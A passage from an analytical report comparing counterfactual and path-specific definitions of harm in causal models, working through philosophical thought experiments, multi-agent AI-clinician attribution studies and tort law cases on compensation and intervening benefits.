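Both treatments from the earlier example save 80% of patients. Richens and colleagues compare each with no treatment and get an expected harm of 0 for treatment 1 and 0.10 for treatment 2. *Quantifying Harm* takes being cured as the default and gives 0.16 and 0.20, respectively.

The table breaks down the deaths under each treatment as shares of all patients. It was calculated for this report from the same three traits (robustness, resistance and allergy).

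| What would have happened to those who died | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| They would have lived untreated | 0 | 0.10 |
| They would have lived only with the other treatment | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| They would have died under every option | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| All deaths | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Richens and colleagues count only the first row. Comparing each treatment with every alternative adds the second row, which brings both treatments to 0.16. The values match because the people who would die under every option are the same for both treatments, so two treatments with equal death rates must also have equal numbers of avoidable deaths.

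The remaining difference comes from the 4% of patients who would have died anyway. They are allergic to treatment 2, resistant to treatment 1 and not robust enough to survive untreated. If such a patient receives treatment 2, the drug kills her before the disease can. If we hold fixed that the disease does not kill her and take away the drug, she lives. The treatment is therefore an actual cause of her death, which raises the total for treatment 2 to 0.20.

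If she receives treatment 1, the disease kills her. Switching her to treatment 2 would also kill her, and *Quantifying Harm* concludes that no event can be held fixed to save her. But we could hold fixed the fact that she had no allergic reaction. If treatment 2 would then cure her disease, she lives, so treatment 1 also scores 0.20 and the two treatments are tied. The figure of 0.16 requires that treatment 2 fail to cure allergic patients even when they have no reaction. The paper's explanation of why doctors prefer treatment 1 depends on this assumption, but the paper does not write out a causal model for the example because it considers the details unnecessary.

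*Quantifying Harm* makes a stronger point about the default. If the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Under the paper's own rule, with the same assumption about allergic patients, leaving everyone untreated causes an expected harm of 0.46, because half of the patients would die and one treatment or the other would have saved 92% of those who die.

Richens and colleagues reply that medicine usually measures a drug's harms against a placebo or control group. If treatment 1 works less well than treatment 2 for some patients, people call it less effective for them, not harmful. Richens and colleagues also object to comparing each patient's outcome with the one her best treatment would have produced. That may be a fair standard for a doctor who could predict her response, but these doctors cannot.

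### How hard it is to check

Deciding whether an act harms someone under this definition is DP-complete, as is deciding whether the act is an actual cause. A problem in the class DP combines a search for one thing with a check that another does not exist. Here, that means searching for a contingency and checking that no smaller part of the cause would be enough. DP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and the time needed to solve them probably grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case.

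When the candidate cause is a single act, the check is trivial and only the search through contingencies remains. With 10 other variables there are about 1,000 possible contingencies, which a computer can easily search, but with 30 there are about a billion.

Finding all the actual causes of an outcome takes more work. Woydt and colleagues give the first algorithm guaranteed to find them all. Each variable upstream of the outcome can belong to the cause, to the contingency or to neither, so n upstream variables may require on the order of 3ⁿ tests. Shortcuts avoid many of these tests in practice, and the algorithm was feasible on random models with up to 15 variables.

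Beckers and colleagues expect that many policy questions need only a few variables, or that analysts can simplify larger models. *Quantifying Harm* adds that the much faster but-for test often suffices. Richens and colleagues are less optimistic, because even their simple drug model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, which nobody can check one by one. Path-specific harm avoids the search because someone has already chosen the paths.

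### The officer and the two snipers

Richens and colleagues argue that being an actual cause of a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient. In their main example, a soldier is drowning in a river. His officer could swim out to him, but two enemy snipers are watching. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and the second will shoot the soldier if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier.

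Let R = 1 if the officer attempts a rescue, and let S₁ and S₂ equal 1 if the first and second snipers shoot, respectively. The equations are S₁ = R and S₂ = 1 − R, and the soldier lives only if R = 1 and S₁ = S₂ = 0. If we change R to 1, the first sniper shoots and the soldier dies anyway. But if we also hold S₁ at its actual value of 0, nobody shoots and the soldier lives, so the officer's inaction is an actual cause of the soldier's death. It counts as a strict harm if the default is anything better than death.

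Richens and colleagues find this unacceptable, since the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. Total harm is zero. Direct harm is also zero, because the second sniper's shot still kills the soldier if we hold both snipers' actions fixed. Blocking only the path through the first sniper would give a positive harm, but they say nobody asking about the officer has that path-specific harm in mind.

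Their model contradicts their claim that the second sniper clearly harmed the soldier. In their equations, the soldier dies whenever R = 0, whether or not he is shot, because he is drowning. The shot then makes no difference under any contingency, so the model implies that the officer harmed the soldier and the sniper did not. Adding a variable for whether the soldier drowns fixes this, because we can then hold "does not drown" fixed, which makes the shot an actual cause of his death. The officer's inaction is still an actual cause too, so the objection still holds.

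Beckers and colleagues treat the case as a more complicated version of their own story about the officer and the spy, which they set aside as a problem for theories of causation in general. It is fair to leave the problem to those theories, but a definition of harm based on actual causation has it too.

Banning contingencies that the equations rule out would not solve the problem. The ban would exclude the first sniper holding his fire during a rescue attempt, since in the model he always shoots if there is one. But it would also exclude a cannonball hitting a living Batman without killing him, and the heart attack verdict depends on that contingency.

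The case is also a problem for Richens and colleagues. Suppose we leave out the second sniper and let the soldier drown if nobody tries to rescue him. The equations are then the same as in the story of the two thieves, with the officer's inaction in place of Alice's theft and the remaining sniper in place of Eve. Direct harm is now 1 in both stories. To say that Alice does harm but the officer doesn't, Richens and colleagues would have to count different paths in two identical models, as they do for the market theft and the mercy shot.

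### The golf club that would have deterred a robber

The second disputed case is the golf club that would have deterred Eve, discussed earlier as an objection to default actions. Richens and colleagues think that Alice only failed to benefit Bob by keeping the club, and they argue that the other definition implies otherwise. For Eve's robbery to count as a harm, the default must be better than being robbed. But Bob then ends up below the default, and Alice could have prevented this by giving him the club, so she also counts as harming him.

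Beckers and colleagues accept this verdict, and their rule for the amount of harm makes it easier to accept. Let Bob's utility be 0 if he is robbed, 1 if he is left alone without clubs and 2 if he is left alone with them. With a default utility of 1, Alice's choice causes a harm of min(1, 2) − 0 = 1, which includes the loss from the robbery but not the missing clubs. Total harm is 0 if the default action is keeping the clubs and 2 if it is giving them away. Richens and colleagues could also get 1, but only by making the gift the default action and counting just the path through Eve.

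It still sounds odd to say that Alice harmed Bob, since she didn't rob him and didn't know about Eve. The definition treats bringing about a robbery the same as failing to prevent one, and leaves any difference between them to a theory of blame.

### The theft that someone reimburses

In the third case, the definition yields too little harm. Bob has $1. Alice hacks his credit card and steals K dollars. Eve then takes pity on him and gives him K dollars. If Bob's default is the $1 he started with, he does not end up below it, so H1 fails and, by the definition, Alice did not harm him.

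Richens and colleagues think that theft harms the victim whether or not another person later makes up the loss. If we hold Eve's gift fixed and remove the theft, Bob has 1 + K dollars, so the direct harm is K. To get a harm of K from the rule in *Quantifying Harm*, the default would have to be at least 1 + K. Bob would then be entitled to expect more money the more Alice steals, which makes little sense.

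Beckers and colleagues keep their verdict and reply that the claim about stealing makes sense only if "harm" is a moral word, close in meaning to "blame". Total harm is also zero here, because Eve would have given Bob nothing if Alice had not robbed him.

A less drastic reply is that the modeller decides what their model's one outcome variable measures. If it measures Bob's money just before Eve's gift, he is K dollars below the default, so Alice harmed him by that amount. If it measures his money at the end of the week, she did not harm him. Bob could reasonably say both that she harmed him and that she did not. But the verdict then depends on when the modeller chooses to measure the outcome, which is much like choosing the paths.

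### Whether the critics confuse harm with blame

Beckers and colleagues make the charge about blame more generally, partly because forest fires do harm without having any obligations.

One way to test this charge is to replace the person in each disputed case with something nobody could blame.

- **The theft.** A hailstorm smashes Bob's greenhouse, and his insurer pays for a new one the same day. Many people would still say that the storm harmed him, so their verdict on the theft need not come from blaming Alice.
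- **The golf club.** Eve robs Bob because a streetlight has failed. It sounds natural to say that the failure harmed him, which supports Beckers and colleagues. But Alice never gave Bob a club in the first place, so a closer parallel is a streetlight that nobody ever built. It sounds strange to say that its absence harmed him.
- **The officer.** A drifting log could have carried the soldier ashore, but the current takes it elsewhere. The first sniper would have shot him if the log had reached him, and the second shoots him because it did not. It seems wrong to say that the current harmed him, though nobody blames a river.

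The charge is therefore most convincing when the judgment about a case depends entirely on a motive or an obligation, as it may in the mercy shot. It is not enough to dismiss the three cases here.

### Contingencies and paths

Beckers and colleagues noticed that Richens and colleagues can imitate a contingency by choosing suitable paths, but said it was unclear whether the two methods would always agree. The following argument, worked out for this report, settles the question using the definitions.

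Every harm that the actual-causation test finds is also a harm along *some* set of paths, because a choice of paths can reproduce any contingency. Suppose an act counts as a harm under H1 and H2, and the default action is the alternative act in H2. Blocking every arrow into the variables in the contingency, and leaving all other arrows open, gives those variables only their actual inputs, so they keep their actual values. Everything else responds to the alternative act as usual. The outcome is then the same as in AC2 and better than what happened, so the path-specific harm is positive.

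The reverse is false. Suppose a patient takes a drug, so A = 1, and the default is A = 0. The drug reaches his bloodstream (M = A) and has a toxic side effect (N = M). He recovers only if the drug is in his blood and the side effect is absent:

Y = M × (1 − N)

In the actual case, M = N = 1, so Y = 0. To find the harm through the side effect alone, we block the arrow from M to Y. When A changes to 0, N becomes 0, but M stays at 1 in the equation for Y. Then Y = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. If recovery is worth 1, the path-specific harm is 1.

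No contingency gives this result:

| Variables held at their actual values | M | N | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| N | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| M and N | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Recovery requires M to be 1 in the equation for Y and 0 in the equation for N. Blocking a single arrow achieves this, but holding a variable fixed does not, because the variable then has the same value in every equation.

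Richens and colleagues describe the actual-causation verdict on the officer as "somewhat analogous" to taking the largest path-specific harm over every set of paths. The two can differ, as in this example, where the largest path-specific harm is 1 but the drug did no harm by the actual-causation test.

That verdict is plausible, because the patient would not have recovered without the drug either. By the same test, the side effect did harm him, because removing it while the drug was in his blood would have cured him. So the drug caused the side effect, and the side effect caused the failure to recover, but the drug did not cause that failure. A chemist trying to improve the drug has reason to count a harm of 1, but someone deciding whether to take it as it is does not.

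Such offsetting effects can disappear from population figures too. In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) measure harm as the share of people whom a treatment makes worse off, and they calculate this share separately for each path. In one of their examples, nobody is worse off overall, but the treatment's direct effect harms half of the people and its effect through the mediator makes up for that harm. For the other half, the effect through the mediator cancels a direct benefit, as the side effect did for the patient.

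If the default is no better than the good outcome that people in the first half end up with, H1 fails, as it did for the reimbursed theft, so the actual-causation test finds no harm to them. For the second half, the result depends on how untreated people would fare with the mediator at its treated level, which the example doesn't specify.

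## Rules for choosing which paths count

In most of the disputed cases, whether there is a harm depends on which paths the modeller counts. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller can therefore choose paths to get a desired result, and they ask for a more principled way of choosing them.

Richens and colleagues reply that researchers have to choose a baseline and paths for treatment effects too, and that the rival definition also requires someone to supply a default utility.

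They are right about the default utility. In all six cases discussed below, the act or event is an actual cause of a worse outcome, so it counts as a harm if the default utility is set above the victim's actual utility and not if it is set lower. But the same default utility applies to everyone in a case. If it is low enough that Alice does not harm Bob by taking his golf clubs, then Eve would not have harmed him by taking them either. Richens and colleagues rely on this constraint when they argue that the drowning soldier's default utility must be above the utility of death, because the second sniper clearly harmed him. The choice of paths for Alice does not constrain the choice of paths for Eve in this way.

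The comparison with treatment effects is weaker because researchers who run a trial are expected to choose the baseline before they see the results, while Richens and colleagues choose the paths after consulting their intuition about who harmed whom. Readers would not trust a trial analysis if the control group were picked that way.

To answer the objection, a rule for choosing paths must not depend on already knowing the verdict, and it must give an answer in cases its author never considered. It should also cover natural events, such as forest fires.

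### Five rules and six cases

Richens and colleagues don't state a general rule, but their remarks suggest two of the five below.

- **Every path.** Calculate total harm.
- **Direct path only.** Hold every mediator at its actual value.
- **Not through others.** Set aside any effect that passes through another agent's choice. Richens and colleagues do this when they ask how harmful robbery is in itself.
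- **Not through others unless intended.** Set aside the same effects, but include one if the agent acted in order to bring it about. This generalises their appeal to Alice's motive in the mercy shot.
- **Any paths.** Look for a set of paths that gives a positive harm, and take the largest figure.

The table applies each rule to six cases from the previous sections. An act and its immediate success count as one event, so holding the mediators fixed does not hold the robbery itself fixed. The default is that the act or event does not occur, except in the officer's case, where the default is that he attempts the rescue.

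| Case | Usual verdict | Every path | Direct path only | Not through others | Not through others unless intended | Any paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thieves | Harm | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Petty thief in the market | Harm | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mercy shot | No harm, though some disagree | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Heart attack before the cannonball | Harm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car steering into the fence | Disputed | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
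| Officer and drowning soldier | No harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Counting every path gives zero harm in all six cases, while allowing any choice of paths gives positive harm in all six. So Beckers and colleagues are right that a modeller who can choose paths freely could find either harm or no harm in each case.

These two rules also meet all the requirements above, so anyone willing to accept their verdicts can easily answer the objection. Counting every path means neither the thefts nor the heart attack did any harm. Accepting any paths means the officer harmed the soldier, and a drug did harm when its side effect merely cancelled its own benefit. Under the matching rule for benefits, Captain would get credit for saving Victim from the shot that Captain himself ordered.

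Counting only the direct path does much better, and disagrees with the usual verdict only on the mercy shot. But this is partly because the direct harm in these cases is immediate. Suppose a zookeeper leaves a cage open and a tiger mauls a visitor. The keeper's carelessness affects the visitor only through the tiger, so the direct harm is zero. A modeller can also turn a direct path into an indirect one by adding a variable in the middle, so people who accept this rule can still disagree about which variables to include.

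The equations for the petty thief and the mercy shot match, as do those for the two thieves and the one-sniper version of the soldier's story, so no rule that uses only the equations can give different verdicts within either pair. Labelling some variables as people's choices doesn't help, because the labels match too. Different verdicts require information from outside the model, such as the agent's motive.

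### Setting aside other people's choices

Richens and colleagues say that we usually exclude a path because we do not regard certain outcomes as natural consequences of the act. This makes sense for the two thieves. Eve's decision to rob Bob is her own, and it seems odd for her presence to make Alice's theft harmless.

The heart attack case has almost the same structure, but the backup is a cannonball. Nobody makes a choice between the heart attack and Batman's death, so the rule excludes nothing and the harm is zero. The rule therefore gives opposite results in two cases of preemption because the backup is a person in one and a cannonball in the other. If Eve were a robot programmed to steal golf clubs, we would have to decide whether the robot is an agent before we could say whether Alice harmed Bob.

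If we extended the rule to natural backups, we would ignore any threat that the act removed. The heart attack would then count as a harm, but so would most surgery. Removing an inflamed appendix leaves a scar and prevents a rupture, but only the scar would count under the extended rule.

The rule also fails when someone does harm through another person. If a gang leader orders a killing, his order affects the victim only through the killer's decision to obey. Excluding that path gives a harm of zero, although the victim would be alive if the leader had said nothing.

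Research on responsibility offers a different way to treat other people's choices. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers groups of agents who together bring about a bad outcome. It measures what some of them contributed by assuming that all the others act to make the outcome as unlikely as possible. An agent therefore can't escape responsibility by pointing out that someone else would have behaved badly.

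The paper does not propose this as a test for harm, but we can try it as one. If Alice had left Bob alone, we would assume that Eve did too, so Alice harmed him. If the officer had attempted the rescue, we would assume that neither sniper fired, so he harmed the soldier. The mercy shot also counts as a harm, because without it we would assume that Eve let Bob go. We can make this assumption without first deciding whether there was harm, and it is easy to apply to new cases. But it means judging people by what would have happened in a better world than theirs, which is hardest on those who act because the world is bad. Because cannonballs cannot behave well or badly, the assumption also doesn't help with the heart attack case.

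### Adding the agent's purpose

Including the effects that an agent intended gives the desired verdict on the mercy shot. It also solves the problem of the gang leader, because he intended the killer to carry out his order.

The rule needs careful wording, however, because Alice, the thief in the market, did in one sense act to stop Eve. She moved early because she had seen Eve and wanted to reach Bob's money first. To keep the path through Eve excluded, the rule must depend on whether Alice was trying to benefit Bob by stopping Eve, which she wasn't.

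Beckers and colleagues describe a more troublesome case. Two camps stand close together, one housing refugees and the other rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. A military drone, whose decision depends only on the refugees' expected welfare, misidentifies the refugee camp as the rebel camp and bombs it. The refugees would have died anyway in the rebels' attack, but Beckers and colleagues think the drone harmed them.

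The bombing was meant to protect the refugees by stopping the rebels, so the rule includes the path through the rebels' attack, and the harm is zero. We could change the rule to include an intended effect only if it actually left the victim better off. The rule would then give the right verdict on both the drone and the mercy shot, but only because we added a clause after seeing a verdict we disliked. Beckers and colleagues were objecting to this kind of after-the-fact change.

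The rule also makes harm depend on motive even when the victim's fate is the same. Suppose the officer stays on the bank because he is afraid. Both snipers' decisions remain excluded, so the harm is zero. Now suppose he stays because he wants the second sniper to shoot the soldier. The path through the second sniper then counts, but the path through the first does not. We therefore compare what happened with a rescue during which neither sniper fires, and the harm is 1. The second officer is a much worse man, but the soldier would have died whatever either officer did.

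A rule that excludes paths through other people's decisions unless the agent wants those decisions is too lenient on people who cause harm carelessly. Suppose a dealer sells a gun to an obviously violent customer, who then shoots someone. The dealer wanted only the money, so the rule excludes the path through the customer's decision to shoot and implies that the dealer did no harm.

Adding purposes does not help with natural events either. A heart attack has no purpose, so the verdict on Batman's death is still wrong. Under the rule, a falling rock that killed Bob just before Eve began would also count as harming him, but Alice's bullet would not, even though it did exactly the same thing to him.

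### When agents act more than once

In all these stories, each person makes at most one relevant decision. When several agents keep responding to one another, even defining what it means to exclude someone's choices becomes harder.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) studies a simulated hospital where an AI system recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A clinician can override each recommendation. Suppose the treatment fails, and a simulation shows that a different recommendation would probably have led to success. That recommendation may have been better for the patient, or it may only have prompted the clinician to act differently.

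If we measure the effect that passes through the clinician by blocking the other arrows, we can miss some of that effect. This method keeps the AI's later recommendations as they were and lets the alternative treatment affect the patient only through the clinician's response. Suppose a clinician ignores the AI and takes over whenever the patient's condition becomes critical. The alternative treatment would have changed the patient's condition, and so changed when the clinician took over. But the calculation always gives zero for this clinician, because the arrow from treatment to condition is blocked.

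Reopening that arrow causes the opposite error. The calculation then includes what the treatment did to the patient's body, so it can show an effect "through the clinician" even if the clinician never overrides anything.

Triantafyllou and colleagues solve this by comparing three scenarios:

1. The AI makes the alternative recommendation, and everyone responds naturally.
2. Events unfold as they actually did.
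3. The AI's recommendations are all as they actually were, but the clinician does what they would have done in scenario 1.

The difference in outcome between scenarios 3 and 2 is the effect that passes through the clinician. Ordinary path-specific effects can't express this quantity, because they compare only two scenarios.

These effects can be large. The researchers looked at alternative recommendations that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even when the clinician trusted the AI fairly strongly, close to 40% of these had an effect above 0.75 through the clinician alone. So excluding the clinician's choices could reverse the verdict on many of the AI's recommendations.

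Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using the same idea to define the harm an action causes through a chosen set of agents. We could then state a rule in terms of people instead of arrows, which is closer to how anyone would argue about it, but we would still have to decide which people to choose.

### Reporting several figures

Another response is to report every figure rather than choose which paths count, as Yan and colleagues do with the shares of people harmed directly, indirectly and overall.

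Yan and colleagues apply their method to Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that offered low-income families vouchers to move to neighbourhoods with less poverty. Earlier studies found that the programme improved adults' mental health on average. Yan and colleagues estimate that the offer nevertheless worsened the mental health of at least 27% of participants through channels other than neighbourhood poverty. This estimate would be more useful than the average to a housing agency that wanted to improve the programme, because it suggests looking at other things that change when a family moves.

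Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, also avoid selecting paths. They note that the number of paths can grow exponentially and that many have no clear practical meaning. They split the total effect of an action into a part that passes through all the agents' later decisions and a part that passes through the state of the world. In one simulated sepsis case, the treatment failed, but would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. They attribute 45.6% of this effect to how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition.

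Neither method can detect the harm from Alice's theft of the golf clubs. Yan and colleagues measure direct harm with the mediator set to the value it would have had without the treatment. In this case that means Eve robs Bob, so Alice's theft does no direct harm. The harm through Eve is also zero, because Alice has taken the clubs whatever Eve does. The total harm is zero as well.

Pearl's identity can split a total effect of zero in two ways. Starting with the direct effect gives 0 = 1 − 1, as in the earlier calculation, and the 1 shows that Alice took something. Starting with the effect through Eve, as Triantafyllou and colleagues do, gives 0 = 0 − 0. So someone who wants to report everything still has to choose where to start, and in a case of preemption one of the two starting points hides the loss.

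*HANSARD* (2026) proposes a system for investigating incidents that involve several AI agents. The system measures an agent's effect by replaying the recorded events without that agent's action and letting the other agents compensate. It also reports how many agents' inaction investigators had to hold fixed. For the two thieves, it would report that Alice's effect was zero, with one agent held fixed, so a reader could see that Alice made no difference only because Eve was ready to take her place.

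*HANSARD* also compares the harm prevented by removing the whole group of agents with the harm prevented by removing them one at a time. Spreading an act across several redundant agents can reduce each one's individual effect almost to zero, but it widens the gap between the two figures. Removing either thief, Alice or Eve, still leaves Bob without his clubs, while removing both lets him keep them. These reports make it harder to hide a convenient choice of paths, but they don't establish whether Alice harmed Bob.

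### The trial with extra care

Richens and colleagues give an example in which two choices of paths are both useful. In a randomised trial, some patients receive treatment 1, and the rest receive no treatment but get extra care. The question is how beneficial treatment 1 is.

The example has no numbers, so we use the earlier model, in which half of all patients are robust and 40% are resistant to treatment 1. We also assume that extra care would save 40% of the patients who would otherwise die, independently of the other traits. We can compare treatment 1 with what the control group actually received, or hold extra care at the level the treated patients received, which was none.

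| | Total comparison: untreated patients get extra care | Direct comparison: nobody gets extra care |
|---|---|---|
| Survive with treatment 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Survive without it | 70% | 50% |
| Live because of treatment 1 | 18% | 30% |
| Die because of treatment 1 | 8% | 0% |

The 8% are patients who are not robust, are resistant to the drug and would have responded to extra care (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4). The drug had no effect on them, and they died because being in the treatment group meant missing the care that would have saved them.

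Richens and colleagues think most people who ask how beneficial the treatment is want to know its direct benefit, because the extra care is a flaw in the trial. This seems right if nobody outside the trial would get such care. But if nurses everywhere spend more time with patients who are not on the drug, the extra care is a normal result of withholding treatment. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the drug should then expect survival to rise from 70% to 80%, not from 50%.

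A hospital that gives everyone extra care needs a third figure. If the care works equally well alongside the drug, treated patients die only if they are not robust, are resistant to the drug and do not respond to care (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12). The drug would therefore raise survival from 70% to 88%. This is also a direct effect, but with the mediator held at a different value.

In each version, we can choose the comparison by asking how the mediator will behave in the setting where people plan to use the answer. If withholding the drug will lead to extra care there, we include that path; otherwise we hold care at the level patients will receive. This rule doesn't require knowing in advance whether the drug is harmful, and it works equally well whether the mediator is a nurse, a bacterium or the weather.

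### Choosing paths by the purpose of the question

The trial suggests choosing paths according to what someone wants to know. Norcross takes a similar view of the alternative act, which he thinks depends on the conversation. He responds to Eggleston's criticisms of this view in *Harm, context, blame, and significance*. We can extend the idea to paths by looking at some common reasons for asking about harm.

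**Advising a choice** requires measuring total harm, because the person choosing will face all the consequences. A hospital deciding which recommendation an AI should make must therefore include the effects of the clinician's likely response. The exception is when the chooser can also control the mediator, as in the case of the hospital that gives everyone extra care.

**Evaluating a kind of act** requires setting aside whatever is peculiar to one occasion. Most victims of theft don't have a second thief waiting, so Eve is irrelevant to whether theft is generally harmful. Richens and colleagues use the direct harm of the mercy shot in this way. But other people's choices are sometimes a typical part of how an act does harm. Publishing someone's home address does harm mainly through what strangers do with it, so a general verdict has to include their choices.

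**Explaining a loss** means starting with what happened and looking for what produced it. A pathologist explaining Batman's death would cite the heart attack and ignore the cannonball. This approach is close to what theories of actual causation are meant to capture, and it applies unchanged to natural events. But it doesn't always identify a harm. A historian explaining the soldier's death might well mention that the officer stayed on the bank, because that is why the second sniper fired, but need not think the officer harmed the soldier.

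**Assigning compensation** gives a separate reason to exclude Eve. Suppose Alice could avoid paying for the clubs by proving that Eve would have stolen them. Bob has no claim against Eve, who took nothing, so he would lose his compensation because two people wanted to rob him instead of one. Thieves could then protect themselves by working in pairs. This argument isn't circular, because it doesn't assume that Alice harmed Bob. It doesn't automatically extend to other benefits that follow from a theft, such as a stranger's gift, for which courts have their own rules.

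Choosing paths by purpose doesn't produce the different verdicts that Richens and colleagues wanted. For any one purpose, the petty theft and the mercy shot get the same answer. If we are advising Bob, neither harms him. If we are assigning compensation and exclude Eve, Alice owes Bob a dollar for the theft and owes his family for his life after the shooting. The verdicts differ only if people have different purposes in mind when they hear the two stories, which nobody has shown.

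The method works best for questions about the future, where facts about how a mediator will respond can settle which paths to include. For a past harm, the mediator has already responded, and people can have good reasons to ask different questions. Suppose a patient in the trial died after receiving treatment 1. She would have died without the drug too, so its direct harm is zero. But extra care would have saved her with probability 0.4, so the total harm of being in the treatment group is 0.4. The drug's manufacturer would want the court to use the direct harm, while her family would want it to use the total harm. Both figures are correct, so the court first has to decide whether the case is about the drug or the trial.

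## How law and fairness research select comparisons

Courts have to choose a comparison whenever they award damages, and they publish their reasons. Researchers who study discrimination face a similar choice, because a person's sex or race can affect a decision by several routes, only some of which may be unfair. Neither group set out to define harm. A judge, for example, calculates what the defendant should pay, which may differ from how much harm the defendant did.

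### Harm and compensation

Tort law, which lets people sue for compensation when someone wrongs them, has a standard baseline. Lord Blackburn said in the 1880 *Rawyards* case that damages should put the injured person, as nearly as money can, in the position he would have been in without the wrong. As a harm query, this takes "no wrong" as the default action and counts harm along every causal path.

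Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, accepts this as a rough rule for compensation but denies that it measures harm. In his view, an event harms someone only if it makes one of her interests worse than it was before. Suppose A's fire burns down B's house and, in doing so, uses up the fuel that would have carried a second fire there at exactly the same moment. B is never worse off than she would have been without A's fire, yet Perry thinks it indisputable that A harmed her.

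This condition doesn't require choosing paths. Bob had golf clubs and then had none, so Alice's theft meets it. The theft in the market and the mercy shot also meet it, whereas not giving Bob a present does not. Perry also refuses to subtract benefits from harms, so a rescuer who has to break someone's arm to save her life has harmed her, though the rescue justifies the harm.

The difficult cases are those in which someone stops a patient from recovering, because she seems to have been harmed even though she is no worse off than before. Perry tentatively suggests that she lost a natural potential to heal. He concedes that this could lead back to a counterfactual account, and it is hard to see how it could avoid this, since the potential matters only because of the recovery that would have followed.

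When lightning would have burned the house down a few moments later, courts have generally awarded B nothing, or only the value of those few moments. If harm is historical, this needs explaining, because one might expect A to pay for all of it. Perry rejects two explanations. The first is that compensation cannot mean restoring the earlier state of affairs, but he thinks it coherently could. The second is that paying B would give her a windfall, but not paying her would give A one. Perry, who says he wishes he had a better answer, argues that because no award can undo the past, it is reasonable to consider how much worse off the wrong left B, as one factor among several.

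So an award of zero does not show that the court thought nobody was harmed.

### Benefits that follow from a wrong

Accident victims often receive money because of the accident, such as an insurance payout, a fund raised by friends, or a pension from an employer. They wouldn't have received it without the wrong, so a strict reading of *Rawyards* would deduct all of it from the damages. Courts often refuse to do this. The main exception, which American lawyers call the collateral source rule, prevents a defendant from reducing the damages by pointing to benefits that the victim received from an independent source.

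In the leading English case, *Parry v. Cleaver* (1969), the House of Lords voted three to two not to deduct a police constable's disablement pension from his lost earnings. His injuries had forced him to leave the police, and he had been required to contribute to the pension. If he had lost £1,000 in wages and received £400 in pension, he would have been £600 worse off, but the defendant would have owed him £1,000.

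Under the approach in *Parry*, which the judges discussed in *Cantwell v CICB*, a pension for ill health counts against a lost retirement pension but not against lost wages. The same monthly payment is therefore deducted only for the years in which the constable would have been retired.

People usually defend the rule by saying that the victim paid for his insurance, and that donors mean to help him, not the driver who hit him. The Scottish Law Commission treated the question as one of social and legal policy more than logic, and doubted whether the same principles apply to gifts, insurance, pensions and state benefits alike. Ireland's Law Reform Commission recommended deducting insurance payments, with an exception that depends on who paid the premiums. In England, the Law Commission's *Damages for Personal Injury* drew officials' attention to the argument that deducting more benefits would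 cut the cost of the tort system. These reasons concern who should bear a cost, so they could settle what Alice owes Bob after someone reimburses him for what she stole, but not whether she harmed him.

The reasoning in a commercial dispute, the UK Supreme Court's *Globalia Business Travel S.A.U. v Fulton Shipping Inc of Panama* (2017), might also apply here. In the case, known as *The New Flamenco* after the ship, a company had hired a cruise ship until November 2009 but returned it in October 2007. The owners sold it for $23,765,000. By November 2009 it was worth only $7,000,000. An arbitrator credited the company with the $16,765,000 difference, which was more than the claim for lost profits, so the owners would have recovered nothing.

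The Supreme Court decided for the owners because the breach had not caused the benefit. It did not require a benefit to be of the same kind as the loss. Losing the hire did not force the owners to sell the ship, which they could have done at any time, including during the hire. The early return was at most the occasion for the sale. Income from shorter hires would have counted, because it would have replaced the income they lost. The owners were free to choose whether to sell the ship or take shorter hires, so the court was not simply excluding the effects of free choices.

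Summers (2017) observes that the arbitrator apparently thought the sale would not have happened without the breach. If that is right, the court set aside a real effect of the breach, much as someone measuring path-specific harm would. But the court also disputed the counterfactual, since nothing showed that the owners would otherwise have sold the ship in November 2009. This dispute is about what follows from the default action, so choosing different paths would not resolve it.

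The court also reasoned that if the ship's value had risen after the sale, the owners could not have claimed the lost gain from the company, so the company could not claim credit when the value fell. Perry reasons similarly about a taxi driver who carelessly crashes and breaks a passenger's leg. The injury makes the passenger miss a flight on which everyone dies. If a coincidence of this kind had injured the passenger further, the driver would not have been liable for the further injury. Perry therefore thinks a lucky coincidence should not reduce what the driver owes, though he concedes that there are respectable arguments for the opposite view.

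We can apply the test to the two thieves without first deciding whether Alice harmed Bob. If we would not blame Alice when her theft leads Eve to steal a bicycle, we should not credit Alice when her theft leads Eve to call off a robbery. The test does require a view about the reversed case, where Alice's theft leads Eve to steal, and that view may be just as controversial.

### Two injuries, one after the other

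In September 1964 a car hit Mr Baker and left him with a stiff ankle. In November 1967, before his claim came to trial, a robber shot him in the same leg, and surgeons had to amputate it. The driver's lawyers argued that Baker's disability now came from the amputation, so the driver should pay only for the three years before the shooting.

In *Baker v Willoughby* (1969), the House of Lords rejected this argument. Lord Reid reasoned that damages compensate a person for what he can no longer do, not for the injury itself. Baker could not move about freely or earn what he used to, and the shooting had not reduced either loss. His disability now had two causes. The judges restored the full assessment of £1,600, less a quarter for Baker's own carelessness in crossing the road.

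Lord Pearson found the driver's argument "formidable" but thought it led to manifest injustice. He explained the problem with letters, which we replace with invented numbers. Suppose Baker earned £20 a week before the accident, £14 after it and £10 after the shooting. Suppose also that the shooting alone would have reduced his earnings to £10. The table compares his actual £10 with what he would have earned without one or both injuries.

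| What we remove | Weekly earnings | Weekly loss |
|---|---|---|
| The accident only | £10 | £0 |
| The shooting only | £14 | £4 |
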